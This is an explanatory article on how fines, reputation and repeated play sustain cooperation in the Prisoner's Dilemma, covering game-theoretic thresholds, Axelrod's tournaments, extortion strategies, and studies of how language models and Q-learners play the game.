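# Penalties, reputation and repeated play as commitment devices for cooperation among artificial agents

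## The Prisoner's Dilemma and three ways to make cooperation pay

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom the police separately invite to testify against each other. It became the standard model of cooperation between parties who have some reason to cheat, first in the social sciences and biology and then in computer science, where researchers use it to study artificial agents. An artificial agent is any program that picks its own moves. It may follow a fixed rule, learn from reward, or be a large language model that is given a description of the game and outputs a move.

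The same problem arises outside the laboratory. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-driving car that has to cross several lanes of busy traffic. A second car might make room, but only if the first will move along and not stay in its lane. The first car can signal that it will, but once it has the space, it may do better by staying put. Penalties, reputation and repeated dealings are three ways to change that incentive, because each makes an agent that defects lose something later.

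### The game, and why promises fail

The table shows what one player earns. The game is symmetric, so the other player's table looks the same.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 2 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 3 | P = 1 |

By convention, T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the payoff of mutual defection, and S what an exploited cooperator gets. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same four numbers in *CoopEval*, a benchmark for language models in games of this type. They interpret cooperating as giving up 1 point so that the other player gains 2.

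A player facing a cooperator earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. A player facing a defector earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns one point more in both cases, so a player does not need to guess what the other will do. Game theorists call such a move strictly dominant. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

If the players talk first and each promises to cooperate, the payoffs stay the same. A player who believes the other's promise expects to earn 3 by breaking its own and 2 by keeping it. A player who doesn't believe the promise expects to earn 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Communication that binds nobody is called "cheap talk", and Tewolde and colleagues count it among the arrangements that cannot resolve the dilemma. Better information doesn't help either, as Dafoe and colleagues point out, because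 both players already know everything about the game.

A binding promise to cooperate no matter what can fail, because the other player can then defect and get 3. A conditional commitment solves this problem. One player binds itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, so the other player must choose between 2 (both cooperate) and 1 (both defect), and does better by cooperating.

### Commitment devices and credible threats

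A commitment device is any arrangement that makes it credible that an agent will stick to a course of action it would otherwise have reason to abandon. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "soft" devices, which change an agent's incentives, from "hard" ones, which take options away, as when an invading army burns its boats. Fines, reputation and repetition are all soft devices. The agent can still defect, so they work only if they make it prefer to cooperate.

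Game theory gives "credible" a fairly exact meaning here. It starts from the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium, mutual defection. For games that unfold over time, the concept is too permissive, because a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that nobody would carry out.

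Suppose the one-shot game has a second stage in which each player may give up 1 point to destroy 3 of the other's (costly punishment). Both players plan to cooperate and to punish anyone who defects. This plan is a Nash equilibrium because a defector would finish with 3 − 3 = 0, which is worse than the 2 points from mutual cooperation. But if one player defects anyway, the victim has 0 points, and punishing would leave it with −1 and no later stage in which to earn the point back. A victim that cares only about its own score will not punish, and a partner that works this out will defect.

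A subgame perfect equilibrium rules such plans out. The strategies must form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points it would never reach if everyone kept to the plan. Players would carry out any threat that passes this test. Other threats must be backed by an outside enforcer or by a program that follows its rule whether or not doing so is in its interest.

### A fine from outside

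An outside enforcer gives the shortest derivation. Say that an authority catches a defector with probability p and fines it F points. Defection then earns 3 − pF on average against a cooperator and 1 − pF against a defector, while cooperation still earns 2 and 0. Cooperation is the better move in both cases when

pF > 1.

A fine of 5 is enough if the authority catches one defection in four, since the expected loss is 1.25. At the same rate, a fine of 3 gives an expected loss of only 0.75, and defection stays dominant. The threshold is 1 whether the other agent cooperates or defects, because T − R and P − S both equal 1 in this table. With other payoffs, the expected fine pF has to exceed the larger of those two differences for cooperation to be dominant.

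This assumes that agents care about their average payoff, know both p and F, and cannot avoid paying the fine. It also assumes that the authority never fines cooperators. If it fines them with probability e, the condition becomes (p − e)F > 1, so if the authority cannot tell cooperators from defectors, no fine is large enough. Whether the money goes to the victim or to nobody does not change the comparison. The biggest assumption is that there is an authority that monitors agents and collects fines for free and has no interests of its own.

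If all those assumptions hold, penalties, unlike repetition and reputation, make cooperation the dominant move in a single encounter, even between strangers, and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium.

### Repetition

When the same two players meet repeatedly, they can punish defection themselves by withholding future cooperation. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability. A match then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is two rounds at δ = 0.5 and five at δ = 0.8. A payoff due k rounds from now counts for δ^k of its face value, because δ^k is the probability that the round takes place. The same calculation applies to an agent that plays forever but discounts future payoffs by a factor of δ per round.

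The textbook strategy for this setting is grim trigger: cooperate until anyone defects, then defect for ever. If both players use it and neither breaks ranks, each earns 2 in every round, for a total of 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects now earns 3 immediately and 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ), cooperation is at least as good when

2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, that is, δ ≥ 0.5.

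In general, the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The numerator is what a player gains today by defecting. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, the amount the defector loses in each later round. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 points and defecting is worth 7. At δ = 0.3, the totals are about 2.9 and 3.4, so cooperation fails.

The threat of endless defection is credible if each player's strategy is to defect forever after either player defects, including itself. Once someone has defected, each player expects the other to defect in every later round, and the best reply to a permanent defector is to defect too, so neither has a reason to relent alone. If each player instead reacts only to the *other's* defections, a player who has just defected has to go back to cooperating with a partner who is about to defect forever, earning 0 a round instead of 1. The University of Helsinki's lecture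 slides *Repeated games* (2005) make this point with a general test, under which a set of strategies is subgame perfect exactly when no player can gain by changing a single action at any point and then returning to its strategy. The strategy that reacts to either player's defection passes this test, while the one that reacts only to the other's fails.

The derivation assumes that players see every past move correctly, never make a move by mistake, and each expect the other to play grim trigger. It also assumes that nobody knows which round is the last. In a match known to last exactly ten rounds, both players defect in round ten because neither can be punished later. They both know this in round nine, so cooperating then can't secure cooperation in round ten, and they defect there as well. The same reasoning, called backward induction, leads them to defect in every earlier round, and it applies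 to a thousand rounds as well as to ten.

Philosophers disagree about how much the players must believe for the argument to work. Critics say that two players who had cooperated for eight rounds need not still expect each other to defect in the ninth. *Backward-Induction Arguments* (2022) defends the conclusion for ideally rational and well-informed players by reading the conditions on rationality as claims about what players *would* do, but grants that it has only limited implications for ordinary, imperfect players. Game theorists usually avoid the problem by letting chance decide when the match ends, which is why the formula contains a probability instead of a number of rounds.

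### Gentler strategies

Grim trigger is very useful in proofs but works poorly elsewhere, because one mistaken defection ends cooperation permanently. Two milder strategies appear throughout the literature. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift also starts by cooperating, then cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round.

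*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) describes how tit-for-tat won Robert Axelrod's two computer tournaments but was later found to have a weakness. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and so on. Generous tit-for-tat ends this cycle by forgiving a defection with probability 1 − c/b, where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit it gives. With c = 1 and b = 2, it forgives half the time. Two players using win-stay, lose-shift recover even faster. After an accidental defection, both defect once and then both cooperate again. Nowak reports that win-stay, lose-shift is the most robust of the three strategies by various measures.

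With the payoffs in the table, the gentler strategies have problems that grim trigger avoids. Tit-for-tat deters defection under the same condition, δ ≥ 0.5, but above that level its threat is not credible. Suppose δ = 0.8 and one of two tit-for-tat players defects once. If the victim retaliates, the two fall into alternating defections, and the victim collects 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, worth about 8.3 points. If the victim ignores the defection, both return to cooperation and it collects 10. The victim therefore does better to forgive, and a partner who knows this has less reason to fear retaliation.

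Win-stay, lose-shift is too lenient to sustain cooperation with the payoffs in this table. A defector gains 1 point this round and loses 1 point in the next, when both players defect. Because the next round happens with probability below 1, the expected loss is smaller than the gain, and defecting is worthwhile at every δ. The strategy needs a larger gap between R and P to sustain cooperation, so its good record elsewhere does not automatically carry over. It also does badly against a permanent defector, because it returns to cooperation every second round and the defector exploits it each time.

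### Reputation

All these strategies require the same two players to meet again, but reputation can work without repeat meetings. In direct reciprocity, an agent responds to how its partner treated it, while in indirect reciprocity it responds to how its partner treated others. Dafoe and colleagues compare a good reputation to collateral, which an agent stands to lose if it cheats in a one-off encounter.

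Researchers usually study this in the donation game, where a donor decides whether to pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. If both players act as donor and recipient at once, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. With c = 1 and b = 2, adding one point to every payoff gives the payoffs in the table.

Nowak derives the condition for cooperation by pitting two types against each other. Defectors never help. Cooperators help everyone except those whom they know to be defectors, and q is the probability of knowing a partner's record. Among cooperators, a cooperator earns b − c per meeting. A lone defector among them receives the benefit only from partners who do not know its record, which gives it b(1 − q). Cooperators come out ahead when b − c > b(1 − q), or

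q > c/b.

With the numbers used here, a partner's record has to be known more than half the time, which is also the threshold for δ. Nowak's condition for repeated play, derived by setting tit-for-tat against permanent defection, is that the probability of another round exceeds c/b. The thresholds match because the payoff tables for repeated play and reputation are identical up to a constant factor. In repeated play, a defector exploits its partner in the first round and is refused cooperation in the rest, while under reputation it exploits the partners who don't know its record and is refused by everyone else. *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019) sets up the same reputation model with general payoffs, and the condition becomes q > (T − R)/(T − P), the grim trigger formula with q in place of δ.

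The simple formula depends on strong assumptions. *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* states two that are standard in such models, that the population is infinitely large and that no pair meets twice, which rules out direct reciprocity. Reputations are either good or bad. In Nowak's version, nobody mistakes a cooperator for a defector, and gathering information does not reduce anyone's payoff.

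The two-type model also assumes that a cooperator who refuses to help a known defector keeps its good reputation, but an onlooker who sees only the refusal cannot distinguish it from selfishness. Whether this punishment damages the punisher's reputation depends on the community's norm. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* explains that a norm has two components: a rule for how to act towards people of a given reputation and a rule for how to update reputations afterwards. Under more elaborate norms, the judgement of the donor depends partly on the recipient's reputation. The model also leaves out second-order free riders, who help everybody, including defectors, and leave the burden of punishing to others. While defectors are absent, these agents earn exactly as much as the discriminating cooperators, so nothing stops their numbers from drifting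 upwards until defection becomes advantageous again.

### Too many equilibria

Meeting the thresholds makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The reason is a family of results that game theorists call the folk theorem, because it circulated among them before anyone published it. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham state a simple version in *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*. If a combination of moves gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, and the players are patient enough, then the infinitely repeated game has a subgame perfect equilibrium in which they make those moves in every round. The proof again uses grim trigger, with the one-shot equilibrium as the punishment.

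Stronger versions cover far more than mutual cooperation. In the table's game, patient players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs in which both get more than 1, including some very unequal ones. Suppose both players always cooperate, except that the first defects in every third round. The first then averages 7/3 and the second 4/3. The second player is exploited, but it still does better than the 1 it would get from permanent defection, so it has no reason to deviate if δ is close enough to 1.

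Permanent defection also remains an equilibrium. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham note in *Discounted Repeated Games* that repeating a one-shot Nash equilibrium is always a subgame perfect equilibrium of the repeated game. If the other player will defect in every round whatever happens, a player who cooperates loses a point each time and gains nothing, however high δ is. Reputation has the same weakness, since it has no value where nobody rewards it. In Nowak's analysis, a population of defectors resists a small number of cooperators under both repeated play and reputation.

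Under Nowak's payoffs, if b = 2, c = 1 and the probability (of knowing a player's record, or of another round) is 0.8, cooperators outperform defectors only when they make up more than a quarter of the population. Below that share, defection spreads, even though 0.8 is well above the threshold of 0.5.

### Agents that have to learn

An equilibrium is a state that no agent has reason to leave on its own, but identifying one doesn't explain how agents reach it. A learning agent has to find a strategy, whereas with a fixed program the programmer has already chosen it.

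The simplest learner in the cases that follow uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, which means learning from numerical reward by trial and error. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, its current estimate of the long-run reward from taking that action in that state and acting as well as it can afterwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma the state is often just the pair of moves from the previous round. After taking action a, receiving reward r and arriving in a new state s′, the agent updates one entry:

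Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the estimate, and γ is the discount factor, which has the same role as δ. The bracketed term is the reward plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value the agent expected. The agent usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but occasionally picks one at random to explore.

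When such an agent plays against a grim trigger player and γ = 0.8, the true values after a round of mutual cooperation are the totals from before, 10 for cooperating and 7 for defecting. But the agent has to estimate these values from play. If all its entries start at zero and α = 0.1, its first cooperation raises one entry to 0.2 and its first defection raises the other to 0.3, so defection looks better. The agent needs many more updates, probably over many matches, before its estimates reflect the cooperation it loses by defecting.

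In policy-gradient learning, the agent adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly instead of keeping a table of values. It usually does this by changing the weights of a neural network. An action becomes more likely if the rewards that followed it were higher than usual, and less likely if they were lower. Researchers prefer this method for games with too many situations to list in a table.

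A language-model agent receives the rules and the history of play as text, and its reply contains the move. Its weights usually stay fixed during the game, so it adapts only to what is in the text it receives. It also has knowledge from training, which may well include a good deal about the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Learners can miss a cooperative equilibrium for several reasons. The most basic is that mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so neither agent gains by cooperating alone, since its payoff would drop from 1 point to 0. Both would have to try cooperating at the same time, and keep at it long enough to notice the gain. Exploration also disrupts the strategies that sustain cooperation. If each of two agents picks at random in 5 percent of rounds, and half of those picks are defections, an accidental defection occurs about once in twenty rounds, and under grim trigger the first one ends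 cooperation permanently. Finally, Q-learning provably finds the right values when the environment stays fixed and the agent tries every action in every situation often enough, but this guarantee doesn't apply when the other agent is also learning, because its behavior keeps changing.

The general guarantees that do exist for several learners at once can work against cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues mention one for "no-regret" learners, which in the long run do at least as well as the best single action would have done against the moves they faced. Such learners converge to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a looser concept than Nash equilibrium. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the best single action is always defection, so these learners are guaranteed to learn to defect.

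Language models can in principle find an equilibrium by reasoning rather than by chance, but that does not determine which equilibrium they will play. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition and a sufficiently detailed reputation system can each support full cooperation in subgame perfect equilibrium, using strategies that can be stated in a few lines. But the language models they tested cooperated far more under repetition than under reputation.

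## Axelrod's tournaments and their repetition with language models

The most direct way to study repeated play among artificial agents is to write strategies as programs and let them play each other. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, did this twice around 1980 and described the results in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He used the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which later studies often copy.

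The first tournament had 14 entries, plus a program that moved at random. Each program played every other program and a copy of itself in matches of 200 rounds, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times. A program's score was its average total per match, so mutual cooperation in every round would earn 600 points. Tit-for-tat, which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted, was the simplest entry and won with 504. The eight entries that were never the first to defect took the top eight places, with scores from 472 to 504. The best of the others scored 401.

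Entrants in the first tournament knew that each match lasted 200 rounds, so backward induction applied. For the second, Axelrod gave each match a 0.00346 probability of ending after each round, which gives a median length of 200 rounds. In practice, he drew five match lengths in advance, from 63 to 308 rounds, and used them for every pairing. He received 62 entries from people who had his analysis of the first tournament. Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat again, and it won again.

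### Why tit-for-tat won

Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to four properties. It is nice (it is never the first to defect), retaliatory (it defects right after the other player does), forgiving (it returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does) and clear (an opponent can work out its strategy).

Tit-for-tat can never finish a match ahead of its opponent, because it defects only after the other player has. It still came first in Axelrod's tournaments because it scored fairly well against nearly every program, while the programs that tried to exploit others got stuck in long runs of retaliation.

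The evidence for niceness is good. In the second tournament, all but one of the top fifteen programs were nice, and all but one of the bottom fifteen were not. The evidence for the exact degree of forgiveness is much weaker. Axelrod calculated that tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. But when someone entered it in the second, it came 24th, because some of the new programs were good at exploiting leniency. The tournaments could not really test clarity, because no entry matched tit-for-tat in everything except being hard to read.

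Axelrod knew that the winner depends on the field. The best reply to a permanent defector is to defect forever, and the best reply to grim trigger is to cooperate, so no strategy can be best against both. To check how much this mattered, he recalculated the second tournament for six altered fields. Tit-for-tat came first in five and second in the other, which is decent evidence of robustness, although all six fields were built from the same entries. The field was very different in a 2004 anniversary competition, where a team from the University of Southampton submitted dozens of programs that identified each other by a coded sequence of opening moves. Some of them then played to raise the others' scores at the expense of their own. The team took the top three places with a method that had little to do with Axelrod's four properties.

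### What one mistake does

Programs in Axelrod's tournaments always made the move they intended. The table shows what happens if player A defects by accident in round 2. The first letter is A's move and the second is B's.

| Round | Tit-for-tat | Generous tit-for-tat (one possible course) | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| 2 (mistake) | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 3 | C, D | C, D | D, D |
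| 4 | D, C | C, C | C, C |
| 5 | C, D | C, C | C, C |

The tit-for-tat players keep taking turns defecting until there is another mistake. With the payoffs from the previous section (3, 2, 1 and 0), each averages 1.5 points a round, down from 2.

The next mistake is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or to start mutual defection. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects by accident, both defect until another mistake occurs. Over a very long match with rare mistakes, the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. Each player therefore cooperates half the time, as if it were tossing a coin, however rare the mistakes are.

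If generous tit-for-tat forgives with probability g = 0.5, the value from the previous section, an accidental defection leads to one retaliation on average, though the exchange can last longer. A higher g would end retaliation sooner but also make defection more rewarding. A permanent defector gets 3 points when forgiven and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2g. At g = 0.5 this equals the 2 points from mutual cooperation, and at any higher g permanent defection would be the better reply.

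Two players using win-stay, lose-shift always return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection, without relying on chance. The accident lowers their combined score by 3 points, compared with an average of 2 for the generous pair.

### Extortion

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent* (2012), William Press and Freeman Dyson found a family of "zero-determinant" strategies, with which one player can force a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other does. A player using an extortion strategy, one of this family, can keep their own gains above P, the payoff for mutual defection, at a fixed multiple of the other player's. This disproved what most people had assumed for about thirty years, that no simple strategy could reliably get the better of an opponent that adapts.

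The example below uses the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a multiple of three. The extortioner looks only at the last round.

| Last round (extortioner, other) | Chance of cooperating next | Change from its last move | (own payoff − 1) − 3 × (other's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 0.8 | −0.2 | −2 |
| C, D | 0.3 | −0.7 | −7 |
| D, C | 0.5 | +0.5 | +5 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column counts a cooperative move as 1 and a defection as 0. Over a long match, the changes it lists must average zero, because the extortioner's cooperation rate cannot rise or fall forever. The last column is always ten times the third, so it also averages zero. The extortioner's average score therefore exceeds 1 by three times as much as the other player's does.

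Against this strategy, an opponent that always cooperates earns about 1.43 a round, while the extortioner earns 2.29, more than it could get from mutual cooperation. Permanent defection would earn the opponent only 1, so an opponent that adjusts its play to raise its own score moves towards full cooperation, though it still earns less than the extortioner.

When two extortioners meet, each tries to gain three times as much above 1 point as the other. This is possible only if neither gains anything, so both end up with 1 point. An extortioner also gets only 1 point against tit-for-tat, which forces the two scores to be equal. A lone extortioner therefore does badly in a population of tit-for-tat players, who earn 2 from each other. In a population of extortioners, even an unconditional cooperator earns more (1.43) than the extortioners earn from each other.

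Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze replied to Press and Dyson in a 2013 paper whose title ends "Winning Is Not Everything". Their simulations showed that extortioners do not last in an evolving population unless they can recognise each other. In the same year, Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found that extortion can still help cooperation get started in a population of defectors. Press and Dyson's result still holds for two players, but outscoring each opponent is a poor guide to total score. Tit-for-tat had already shown this by winning Axelrod's tournaments without ever outscoring an opponent in a match.

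### Language models as players

Unlike Axelrod's entries, a language model usually enters the game without a written strategy and picks each move as it goes.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested GPT-4, two older OpenAI models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. An earlier version from May 2023 covered GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results concern an early generation of models. The models played ten-round matches against each other and against three fixed programs: one always cooperated, one always defected, and one defected in the first round and cooperated from then on. The payoffs were 10, 8, 5 and 0.

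GPT-4 never cooperated again with the program that defected once. Changing the order of the options, their labels or the unit of payoff made little difference, and the rate of joint cooperation stayed at or below 10 percent in all but two of the variants. This looks like grim trigger, but it is hard to tell because the program never retaliates. From round two, GPT-4 could earn 10 a round by defecting and only 8 by cooperating. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance what the program would do, it defected in every round, which is the best possible reply. It started cooperating again when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

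In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) ran longer matches in which Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo played opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Each match lasted 100 rounds, and they ran 100 matches per setting.

- Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30 percent of rounds against every opponent except one that always cooperated, where its rate was close to 100 percent.
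- Llama 2 cooperated almost never while the opponent's rate was at or below 40 percent, and then switched quickly to cooperation at around 60 to 70 percent.
- GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20 to 40 percent of rounds against opponents that mostly defected, and never reached full cooperation.

None of the three models was nice, forgiving and retaliatory all at once in any setting. However, a random opponent has no memory, so nothing a model does can change its later moves, and always defecting scores highest. The experiment therefore measures how models react to hostility, but not whether they would cooperate to avoid punishment, which is how repetition is supposed to sustain cooperation.

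*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026), a much larger study, tested 25 models on 38 games, including a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. The models played each other and fixed programs such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Rates also changed a lot between versions. Google's rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, while those of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time.

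Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated, and 4.5 percent of the time after a defection. This is close to tit-for-tat, so its 71.5 percent cooperation rate reflects its opponents' behaviour as much as its own. The same behaviour would produce a much lower rate against opponents that defected more often.

The prompt stated that there would be ten rounds, and the models played the last one very differently. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9 percent of first rounds and stayed above 54 percent through round nine, but never cooperated in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9 percent of final rounds, compared with the 10 to 20 percent typical of human players. Affonso suggests that models that cooperate in the final round may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may not be applying backward induction. Gemini's pattern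 is easier to interpret, since it stopped cooperating exactly when the other player could no longer respond.

### Language models as authors of strategies

In 2025, Richard Willis, Yali Du and Joel Leibo used a design closer to Axelrod's. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write whole aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies and then turn them into Python programs. In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the procedure with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude for each style of prompt. The 75 strategies in each set then played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs, with and without a 10 percent chance that a player's move would flip.

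The cooperation rates mostly reflect whether the models were asked to write cooperative or aggressive strategies. Without noise, cooperative strategies cooperated with each other in 99 to 100 percent of rounds for all four newer models. Aggressive strategies cooperated with each other in 41 percent of rounds when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, and in 8 percent or less when any of the other three models did.

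To see which attitude would win, both studies simulated a population of 12 agents, four of each attitude. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied, and each run continued until only one attitude was left. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with each attitude under the standard prompt.

| Author of the strategies | No noise: aggressive / cooperative / neutral | 10% noise: aggressive / cooperative / neutral |
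|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2025) | 14 / 53 / 33 | 16 / 42 / 42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2025) | 4 / 49 / 47 | 15 / 37 / 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 2 / 49 / 49 | 24 / 40 / 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2026) | 2 / 49 / 48 | 20 / 39 / 41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 14 / 42 / 45 | 31 / 35 / 34 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (2026) | 2 / 53 / 45 | 14 / 47 / 39 |

These figures are shares of simulated runs, not rates of cooperation. The even split between cooperative and neutral also matters less than it appears to, because Claude Sonnet 4.6's neutral strategies cooperated with each other in every round. About 98 percent of its noiseless runs therefore ended in a population that cooperates nearly all the time.

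In the 2026 study, noise raised the aggressive share for all 12 combinations of model and prompt. The tit-for-tat arithmetic gives reason to expect this, since with a 10 percent chance of a flipped move per player, at least one move flips in 19 percent of rounds. When there was noise and eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, between 52 and 77 percent of runs ended with aggression, compared with the 67 percent expected by chance alone.

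Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the provider is the best predictor of the outcome, but warns that each provider's model also coded its own strategies, so programming skill may explain part of the difference. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models in this study, whereas slightly earlier small OpenAI models were the least cooperative in Affonso's. The studies tested different models, and writing a cooperative strategy on request is also a different task from choosing to cooperate.

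### How much depends on the prompt

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues tested how far such results depend on details that researchers rarely think about. Two copies of a model played a ten-round game with Axelrod's payoffs, 30 times per condition. Each copy had a persona, a short description of itself as a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. The researchers wrote this persona as plain prose, a descriptive bullet list or a table. Separately, they described the game in neutral, moral or risk-related terms, and presented the history of play as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics.

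A follow-up paper, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, October 2026), gives the full figures. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 percent of rounds with the prose persona and 23.0 percent with the bullet list. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation rate, in percentage points, that each kind of change produced.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
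|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona format | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

The effect of the history's format was statistically significant only for GPT-5.2. Gemini's 13.8 points could be chance.

Part of the persona effect comes from the interaction between players. Switching from prose to a bullet list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 27.1 points against four fixed programs, but by 75.2 points when two copies played each other. This is probably because each copy responds to the other's defections, which amplifies a small change in the willingness to defect. For DeepSeek, the effect was slightly smaller between copies than against the programs.

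This seriously weakens the case for treating a cooperation rate as a fact about a model. Changing the layout of a few lines of persona text shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by more than the 70-point gap between the most and least cooperative of Affonso's 25 models. The audit does not show that every finding is this fragile. Akata and colleagues' result for GPT-4 held under many changes of wording, although they did not vary the layout of a persona.

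Two other studies found more stability. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (June 2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, placed nine open-weight models in networks of about 600 players. Results were consistent across three personas, though cooperation varied widely between models. Their game was also milder, since cooperating with a defector earned no less than defecting against one. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (July 2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, gave 20 personas to four small open models, which talked and played 15 rounds with GPT-4.1 mini. Both sides cooperated in about 74 percent of rounds. Phi-4 and Ministral 3B cooperated in every round of most sessions, even though the personas included a selfish profit-seeker and a man bent on revenge.

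## Pairs of Q-learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Unlike a language model, which brings some knowledge of the game from its training, a Q-learner starts with nearly meaningless value estimates and has to learn from its own payoffs that defecting now lowers later ones. *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) was an early test of whether Q-learners can do this. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, which never changes its rule. They had much more trouble playing against each other, because both learners kept adapting and neither started with a policy that encouraged cooperation. The learners that did best took more past rounds into account, explored for longer and stored their values in a lookup table instead of a neural network.

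Thirty years later, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues ran a much larger experiment of this type and compared the results with human play (*Algorithmic Cooperation*, 2026).

### Twelve versions of the game

The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. The reward for mutual cooperation, R, was 32, 40 or 48, and the discount factor, δ, was 0.50, 0.75, 0.90 or 0.95, which gives twelve settings.

In the main experiment, each algorithm remembered only the previous round, so its table had eight entries, one for each of two actions in each of four states. The learning rate was 0.15. At first the algorithms moved at random, but the chance of a random move fell to one half after about 1,300 rounds and to 1 percent after about 8,800. Each pair played until neither algorithm had changed its preferred move in any state for 100 million rounds, or until they had played a billion rounds. Learning then stopped,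 and the researchers measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds. They ran 1,000 new pairs in each setting.

The human data for eight settings came from earlier laboratory experiments. For the other four, the researchers recruited 240 people in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. Participants played up to 15 matches, each with a new partner and a random number of rounds.

The grim trigger condition, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), gives thresholds of 18/25 = 0.72, 10/25 = 0.40 and 2/25 = 0.08. The table lists each threshold with the percentage of cooperative moves, first for algorithms and then for people.

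| | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold for δ** | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| **δ = 0.50** | 0 / 8 | 0 / 21 | 3 / 45 |
| **δ = 0.75** | 0 / 19 | 0.35 / 60 | 31 / 68 |
| **δ = 0.90** | 9 / 36 | 39 / 80 | 66 / 89 |
| **δ = 0.95** | 38 / 52 | 55 / 83 | 60 / 88 |

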